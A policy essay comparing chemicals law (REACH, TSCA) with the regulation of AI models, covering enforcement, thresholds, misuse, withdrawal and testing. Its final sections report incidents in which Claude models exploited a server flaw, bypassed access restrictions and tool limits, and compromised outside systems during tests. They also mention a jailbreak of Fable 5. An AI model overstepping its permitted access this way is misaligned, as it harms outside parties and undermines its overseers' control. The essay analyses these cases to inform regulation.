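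States can keep restrictions that they adopted before 22 April 2016. They can also copy the federal rule and enforce it themselves, act under their own air, water and waste laws, or require companies to report information. EPA can also grant waivers. Because the pause ends, a slow federal agency cannot block the states indefinitely. For the ten chemicals in the consent decree, the deadline passed in 2023, so states have been free to act while EPA finishes its work.

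Proposals to override state AI laws have been much broader. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on most state regulation of AI, with no federal safety rules to replace it. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium that July. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, called for legislation to override them, and threatened to withhold some federal funds from states with laws the administration considered burdensome.

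An executive order cannot repeal a state law. That takes an act of Congress or a successful lawsuit, so the main developers still have to plan for the laws in California, New York and Colorado.

Supporters of a federal override have a fair point about duplication. A developer releases the same model in every state, and filing a different safety report in each would not make it proportionately safer. California and New York have reduced this problem by making their requirements similar. TSCA suggests a compromise in which a federal agency displaces state rules on a particular danger only after examining it, and the override lapses if the agency misses its deadline. Companies that want uniform rules would then have a reason to support giving the agency the staff it needs to write them.

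### Enforcement of the AI Act's model rules

The Commission alone enforces the EU's duties on providers of general-purpose models. This avoids a weakness of REACH, where ECHA manages the files but national inspectors with different resources and priorities enforce the law. Since August 2026 the Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to take these steps:

1. Request documents and information from the provider.
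2. Evaluate the model if the information is insufficient or the model may pose systemic risks. It can demand access through the developer's interface or by other means, including the source code.
3. Ask the provider to comply with the Act or reduce a serious risk, and make any commitments that the provider offers legally binding.
4. Restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
5. Fine a provider that breaks the rules, supplies misleading information or refuses access.

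A panel of independent scientists can alert the AI Office to a dangerous model, and a company that builds on a model can file a complaint against its provider. Such companies have no duty to report faults to the provider, and the right to complain partly makes up for this.

By late November 2026, the office's only reported actions were the August requests for information and the questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Four months is too short to judge the office, and its first inspection or fine will be a better test. But it asked its first questions within weeks of gaining the power to do so, whereas under the original TSCA, EPA often needed years of rulemaking before it could require a company to test anything.

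About two dozen companies were on the Commission's first list of signatories to the Code of Practice in August 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No Chinese developer was on the list. Companies that do not sign must still show by other means that they comply with the Act, which gives the AI Office more work in assessing the developers it knows least about.

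In 2025 the Commission said the AI Office had more than 125 staff. That total includes people who fund research, promote the use of AI and coordinate policy, so the number who can test a frontier model is much smaller. People with that skill are scarce, and the companies they would inspect can pay them far more than the EU does.

### A few dozen developers and hundreds of thousands of deployers

The difference in numbers is the strongest practical argument for placing some duties on model developers.

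| Regulated group | Approximate number in the EU |
|---|---|
| Developers that received the AI Office's first requests | A few dozen |
| Companies that had registered chemicals under REACH by 2018 | 13,620 |
| Businesses with at least ten staff that use AI | Hundreds of thousands |

The last figure is based on a survey by Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, which found that 20% of businesses with ten or more employees used some form of AI in 2025. Most of these uses are not high-risk, and counting smaller businesses would increase the figure.

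ECHA has roughly 600 staff, or one for every 23 companies that had registered by 2018. The AI Office would need only 30 people to assign one to each of 30 developers. At the user end of the supply chain, the 2017 inspections of exposure scenarios covered 898 companies. A project of the same size would cover about 0.3% of 300,000 AI deployers. Some deployers would improve their practices because an inspector might come, but most could reasonably assume that none would.

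Enforcement can be weak even when only a few companies are regulated. Each developer is rich enough to contest a decision for years, and a government may hesitate to restrict a model on which its hospitals and banks depend. EPA's experience with asbestos and methylene chloride shows that a few determined litigants can undo much of a regulator's work. The AI Office will need evidence that holds up in court, and it will have much less time than EPA to collect it because models change every few months.

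The cost figures for the AI Act are still forecasts. The Commission's 2021 proposal estimated that meeting the requirements for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000 would cost its supplier €6,000 to €7,000, or about 4% of the system's value. Checking compliance might cost another €3,000 to €7,500. These figures predate the rules for general-purpose models and, like the 2003 forecast for REACH, are advance estimates.

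If the costs are mostly fixed, they will fall unevenly, as registration costs did. A €7,000 requirement equals 4% of the value of a €170,000 system but 35% of the value of a €20,000 one. Large developers have an advantage because they can spread the cost of one set of model tests over millions of users. REACH also shows why regulators should collect data on actual costs from the start. The 2013 survey found that tests and information accounted for less than a quarter of what companies spent, so a forecast of testing costs alone would have missed most of the spending. The AI Office could ask each developer how much it spent on evaluations, documents and lawyers, and then assess which of that spending, if any, improved safety.

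## How far AI models resemble chemicals

The record of REACH and TSCA can inform AI regulation only where AI models resemble chemicals in the ways that made those laws work or fail. Few writers have tested the resemblance, and most who mention chemicals do so briefly while arguing for something else.

### Earlier comparisons

Leigh Dodds, a specialist in open data, drew the comparison in a 2020 blog post, *Can the regulation of hazardous substances help us think about regulation of AI?*, and called it a thought experiment. Dodds started from the principle of "no data, no market" and the rules that make companies share the results of animal tests and split the cost. Under a similar law for AI, companies that build well-defined applications, such as facial recognition or self-driving cars, would register their systems, test them by agreed methods and pool some of their data. After a period,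 other companies might gain the right to reuse the trained models, much as they can eventually make a medicine that another company developed.

Dodds's post appeared two years before ChatGPT and doesn't consider general-purpose models, for which its main idea, data sharing, works less well. Chemical companies that sell the same molecule can share a toxicity study, but two developers' models always differ, so a test of one shows little about the other. Developers could still share the tests themselves, including question sets, protocols and secure facilities. Dodds expected data sharing to work only where companies need similar data, which may be true of few applications.

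Later writers have added little. McKernon and colleagues argue for a registry of AI models and discuss REACH in one paragraph, alongside drug, nuclear and pathogen registries. Williams and colleagues cover chemicals and food together in about a page of an appendix. Besides the buyer checks for explosives ingredients, they describe an EU food law that makes each business record whom it bought from and whom it supplied, so that officials can trace a contaminant in both directions. They suggest that companies modifying AI models could keep similar records. Neither paper examines how well REACH worked.

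*AI-relevant regulatory precedents* (Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues, 2024) scored US federal agencies on five measures, including the number of restrictions in their rules, the share of staff with doctorates and the fines they had imposed on large companies. EPA came first, with nearly twice the score of the runner-up, the Federal Reserve. But EPA's highest-scoring rule concerns hazardous air pollutants and is unrelated to TSCA. Two of the measures count words about risk and uncertainty in an agency's rules, which cannot show whether its assessments are good or timely. The paper uses its scores only to suggest case studies. No full-length study of what REACH or TSCA implies for AI models seems to have followed.

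### SB 1047 and the case for regulating uses

Far more people have argued over whether the law should regulate models or their uses. The dispute was especially sharp in California in 2024, over the bill SB 1047. It would have covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 operations to train. Their developers would have had to assess the risk of catastrophic harm and be able to shut the model down completely.

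Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large model, without considering whether the system would operate in a high-risk setting or make critical decisions. He also warned that smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous", according to *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a note in the Washington University Law Review.

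The AI researcher Andrew Ng has put the case for regulating uses most vividly. He compares a model to an electric motor, which somebody can build into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. The motor's maker cannot say which of these is safe. Ng argued that SB 1047 would discourage open research while doing little about the people who misuse AI. Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, sent a letter co-signed by more than 140 of them, objecting that a compute threshold might not reflect what future models can do. Other critics feared that the threat of liability would stop developers from publishing their models. Two years earlier, Alex Engler's *To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move* (2022) had accused the EU of "tunnel vision" for concentrating on models at the expense of how people deploy high-risk ones. (He was a Brookings fellow, and is not the chemicals consultant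 of the same surname.)

Newsom's point about small models is sound, but it is an argument for a better threshold. REACH's threshold has the same flaw, since a very toxic substance made in small quantities does not have to be registered, yet few would conclude that manufacturers should have no duties. An early version of SB 1047 also covered any model that developers could expect to perform as well as those above the compute threshold. Legislators removed that clause after pressure from technology companies.

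The bill's $100 million cost condition made the problem worse. The law review note cites a projection that the price of a 10^26-operation training run would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029. At that price, $100 million would buy about 3.2 × 10^26 operations, so the effective threshold would have more than tripled within five years. The bill let officials revise the compute figure from 2027 but gave them no power to lower the dollar figure.

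Nathan Calvin, who advised on the bill, replied that no law can reach small specialised models, whatever its approach. The note then raises the question of whether regulating large models can be justified on safety grounds at all. It can be if most attackers lack the data and expertise to build a small dangerous model, because without regulation a general model on sale to everyone would give them the help they need.

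Newsom evidently did not object to every law about models, since he signed SB 53 a year after the veto. That law also uses training compute to decide which developers it covers, but it mostly requires them to disclose what they do.

### Harms that deployers cannot stop

Ng's comparison of AI models to motors works best for harm that a business causes in its ordinary work. A bank that uses a biased model to judge loans has an address, keeps records and can change its procedures. The comparison is weaker when users want to cause harm, because they aren't trying to comply. A model might also supply the knowledge that an attacker lacks, whereas a motor adds little to the danger of a bomb.

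Markus Anderljung and colleagues developed this argument in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They point out that a developer may discover a dangerous capability only after release, that safeguards on a released model are hard to make reliable, and that capabilities spread as others copy, steal or reproduce the model. In each case, the developer could do more to prevent the harm before release than any deployer can afterwards.

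In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026), a legal scholar and one of McKernon's co-authors, also starts from the seemingly unlimited range of possible uses. She notes that governments regulate electricity directly as well as the products that run on it, and argues that general-purpose models need the same treatment. The example partly supports both sides, because electricity rules fix a few properties of the supply, such as its voltage, while separate standards cover the safety of appliances. There is no agreement yet on which properties of a model would correspond to voltage.

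Hadfield's argument from governments' ignorance is stronger. A regulator can buy a car or a medical device, take it apart and use public science to predict how it will behave. Outsiders cannot do this with the most advanced models, because developers keep their methods secret and even they do not fully understand why the models work. Hadfield therefore presents her size threshold as the point beyond which governments no longer know what companies have built, not as the point where danger begins. Developers of models above the threshold would have to tell the government, in confidence, how they trained and tested them and what they know about their risks.

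For much the same reason, TSCA requires notice of a new chemical because it is new, even if nobody suspects it is harmful. This is a better answer to Newsom than insisting that large models are always the dangerous ones. But ignorance of what a model can do justifies only a duty to disclose. To restrict the model, a government would still need some evidence of its capabilities.

### Preparing for harm from any source

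Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, disagree with parts of both camps. They expect capable models to stay widely available, so they doubt that society can rely on well-behaved models or on keeping dangerous ones out of people's hands. They also criticise people who mainly want to limit AI adoption to protect existing institutions, citing resistance to self-driving cars as an example. They call resilience the most neglected defence and want to make it central.

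Resilience here means reducing the damage a harmful act can do, regardless of who commits it or which model they use. The closest equivalent in a factory is good general ventilation, which lowers exposure to every solvent in the building, including any that the manufacturer described wrongly. Similarly, a hospital that updates its software promptly is harder to attack, whichever AI model the attacker uses, if any.

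Resilience has an advantage over producer duties, which fail completely against a model from a developer that ignores the law. But it takes time to build. Hospitals can take years to replace old equipment, and a new vaccine needs time for trials and manufacture even if a model designs it in a day. Duties on developers can provide some of that time. Resilience also has no obvious duty-holder. Regulators can use REACH to make a solvent maker commission a study, but preparing for an AI-assisted epidemic would fall to health agencies, laboratories and taxpayers who did nothing to create the danger. Kapoor and his colleagues favour a broad set of defences, so they need not choose between resilience and duties on developers.

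### Fixed molecules and changing models

The toxicity of methylene chloride does not vary from bottle to bottle or change over time. A finished model's weights are also fixed, but what the model can do depends on how people prompt it and which tools it can use. Developers also update their models, sometimes without changing the product's name.

Chemicals, like models, sometimes change in use. Inhance's process, for example, created PFAS that were not in the original plastic. Such changes are normal in AI but exceptional in chemicals law, so a single registration before sale is a much weaker protection for models. Whoever adds tools to a model should test the combination. That will often be an integrator, which strengthens the case for duties further down the chain. When the developer supplies the tools or updates the model, it should remain responsible for testing again.

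A developer's in-house tests can also fail to predict performance elsewhere. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in its maker's internal validation but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it. That tool had one narrow purpose, and the developer of a general-purpose model knows even less about where it will be used. The developer's results therefore cannot replace a hospital's own test of whether a model is reliable for a particular job.

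Applying one model's test results to a similar model is also risky. Read-across, the use of one chemical's test results to assess a similar chemical, works tolerably when the two behave alike, but small changes to a model can have unexpected effects. Hadfield cites an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a model on insecure code. The model then wrote insecure code, as expected, but also advised users who were unhappy with their spouse to hire a hitman. The EU's Code of Practice allows a form of read-across when it waives outside evaluation for a model at least as safe as one already assessed. The AI Office should ask for good evidence before accepting a claim that a model is that safe.

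### How long a test result lasts

Toxicologists have had decades to agree on their methods. They began measuring lethal doses systematically in 1927, but the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, did not adopt its first international test guidelines until 1981. In the early 1970s the biochemist Bruce Ames developed a quick test for whether a chemical causes mutations in bacteria. Creager reports in *To Test or Not to Test* that advocates of TSCA pointed to such tests as a way to screen chemicals for cancer risk, but the 1976 Act did not require them. The bacterial test is now part of the least demanding REACH registration.

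Tests of AI models become outdated much faster than tests of chemicals. Researchers published MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, in 2020, when the best model scored about 44%. GPT-4 scored 86% in March 2023. Once every leading model scores near the top, an exam can no longer distinguish between them, so testers have to write a harder one.

A finding that a model can help a novice make a weapon holds for as long as anyone has the model, but a finding that it cannot holds only until somebody discovers a better way to prompt the model or connects it to better tools. A reassuring toxicity study can also be overturned when scientists develop more sensitive methods, but that usually takes many years. For models, a law could make reassuring results expire after perhaps six months and require the developer to repeat the test with the best methods then available.

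An imperfect test that a regulator can replace is better than none, provided that nobody treats a pass as permanent. Some people argue that AI models change too quickly for regulators to require tests before the tests mature. Under TSCA, American companies kept selling thousands of untested chemicals for decades after a useful test existed, and waiting to test AI models risks a similar delay.

### Copying the product

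A company that wants to sell a second tonne of solvent has to make a second tonne, which requires raw materials, a plant and lorries. Tonnage can therefore limit exposure. A model's weights have no such limit. Take a model with 100 billion parameters and store each parameter in two bytes:

100 billion × 2 bytes = 200 gigabytes

Copying a model of this size over a connection of one gigabit per second takes less than half an hour and leaves the original in place. Running the copy requires expensive hardware, which gives governments some influence through chip makers and cloud companies, but a group that has one good server may need no other hardware.

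Border controls also work badly for something that can be sent over the internet. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control frameworks*, writes that controls on software and data have fared far worse than controls on physical goods. In the 1990s, for example, the encryption program PGP spread worldwide even though American law restricted the export of strong encryption.

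Free copying strengthens the case for imposing duties on developers before release, since later duties would have to follow every copy. It also makes theft more serious than it is for most chemicals. Thieves who steal a tank of solvent will eventually use it up, but the theft of a model's weights may release the model permanently. The AI Act's security duty for the most capable models therefore has no close equivalent in REACH, and it deserves more attention than a comparison with industrial solvents would suggest.

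### Users who intend harm

REACH is mostly designed for users who want to avoid harm and need to know how. A painter who reads that a solvent damages the liver has good reason to open a window, but someone planning a poisoning can use the same data sheet as guidance. Chemicals law deals with deliberate misuse mainly through separate rules, such as buyer checks for ingredients of explosives. In AI, deliberate misuse is among the main reasons for regulating the most capable models.

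Partial compliance reduces accidents more reliably than it reduces deliberate misuse. Suppose ten developers each serve a tenth of all users, and nine of them install a safeguard that works perfectly. If the harm comes from accidents spread evenly among users, it falls by 90%. If it comes from a few determined attackers who try one service after another, it may not fall at all, because they will end up with the tenth developer. The numbers are invented and no safeguard is perfect, but the example shows why a voluntary code is a poor defence against deliberate misuse. A duty to install safeguards has to cover every developer whose model has a dangerous capability.

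Rules on users are still useful against some crimes. Fraudsters who use AI leave a trail of payments and messages, so the police can catch some of them and deter others. Ng's preference for pursuing bad acts is reasonable for crimes like this, which are common and limited in scale. It offers much less protection against someone willing to die in an attack that could kill thousands of people, because prosecution would come too late.

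A chemical supplier should describe every danger as clearly as possible, but an AI developer that published exactly how its model helped testers plan an attack would be giving instructions to hostile readers. The developer therefore has to send the full results to a regulator that can keep them secret.

### Withdrawing a model after sale

EPA can order a manufacturer to buy back a chemical, but it cannot remove vapour that workers have already inhaled. By contrast, a developer that runs a model on its own servers can cut off every customer's access within minutes.

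Access to an AI model can end abruptly. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government ordered the company in June 2026 to cut off two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign staff. Anthropic announced the same day it received the order that it had to disable both models for everyone to be sure of complying.

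The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that somebody had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and replied that the demonstration it had seen revealed only a few minor, known vulnerabilities. This is Anthropic's account, and the government may have known more. The order was aimed at some users but cut off all of them, so its effect was much less targeted than that of EPA's ban on particular uses of methylene chloride.

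The ability to withdraw a model weakens the case for long reviews before release, because a regulator can correct a mistake while the developer still controls the model. Some case for review remains, because withdrawal can't undo an attack that has already happened and helps only if someone notices the problem in time. Customers also need some protection from sudden withdrawals, since a hospital that has built a model into its work could be in difficulty the same day.

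Hadfield would make withdrawal part of a model registry. If business customers' software checked a model's registration each time it called the model, suspending the registration would quickly stop lawful use, even of a foreign developer's model. The check would also cover businesses that run downloaded copies, which the developer cannot switch off. It would not stop people who are willing to break the law.

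### Harm before release

Producers can cause harm before they sell anything. In January 1974, B.F. Goodrich disclosed that three workers at its plant in Louisville, Kentucky, had died of a very rare liver cancer. The plant made the plastic PVC from a gas called vinyl chloride. PVC was far less dangerous than the gas, so warning labels for its buyers would not have helped the people who made it. Regulators responded by cutting the workplace limit for the gas from 500 parts per million to 1.

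Chemical plants can also endanger their neighbours. In 1984, methyl isocyanate gas killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, after it escaped from a storage tank at a plant that used it to make pesticides. The gas didn't come from a product that anyone had bought. Workplace law and the Seveso rules on major accidents exist because product laws don't cover such dangers.

AI models can now affect outsiders during testing and internal use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes cases in which its Claude models did things they should not have done on real websites. The models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, bypassed restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around a tool's limits. Some of the sites belonged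 to American government agencies. Anthropic described the effects as minimal. It then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, 2026).

Earlier in the year, the company had disclosed more serious incidents, in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that the company used one of the models only for internal research. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, although the models had been told that it was not.

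Although the scale is entirely different, these cases look more like Bhopal than Louisville in that the people affected were outside the company and had no connection with the tests. Factory workers are exposed by being in the building, and the company at least knows who they are. But a model with an internet connection could affect almost anybody, and its developer may not find out for months.

Anthropic's search shows how hard such incidents can be to find. Its first review covered about 141,000 records of tests and found three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this review missed some tests with internet access. In August the company found a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned about 481 million records. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to examine more closely, and the company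 found nothing else as serious. Anthropic deserves credit for its thoroughness, but it chose what to search, used its own model to do it and decided what counted as serious, so an outside inspector would want access to the records.

A law that takes effect only when a product is sold does not apply to a model that its developer has never released. A law aimed at deployers may not cover a developer's tests either, even when the model is already on the market. The preamble to the AI Act, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, says that the duties for models should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes, if these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. It adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. But a developer could argue that the Act's exclusion for research and prototyping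 before release still exempts the tests that went wrong.

The American Federal Select Agent Program, one of the precedents McKernon and colleagues describe, requires a laboratory to register if it handles a listed pathogen or toxin, even if it never sells anything. Inspectors check the laboratory's security, and key staff undergo background checks. An equivalent AI rule would apply once a developer has a model with a listed dangerous capability, or has good reason to expect one from a training run. This rule fits the incidents better than one based on sale, although nobody can be sure what a model can do until the developer tests it.

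Testing an AI model can itself create danger. In the cybersecurity incidents, the models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on released versions. This is standard practice, because testers want to know everything a model can do. A law that requires more tests will therefore lead to more models attempting dangerous tasks without safeguards. Toxicologists face a milder form of this problem when they handle concentrated poisons, and their laboratories have rules for it. A duty to test AI models should also come with rules for containing them, starting with independent confirmation that an environment described as offline is in fact offline.

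Penalties need some care because much of what outsiders know about these incidents comes from the company responsible, and a heavy fine for each disclosure would discourage its competitors from looking as hard for their own. In American aviation, pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty, but the protection does not cover crimes or accidents. A similar rule could protect developers that report a minor incident quickly, while still letting a regulator punish those that hide one or repeat the same failure.
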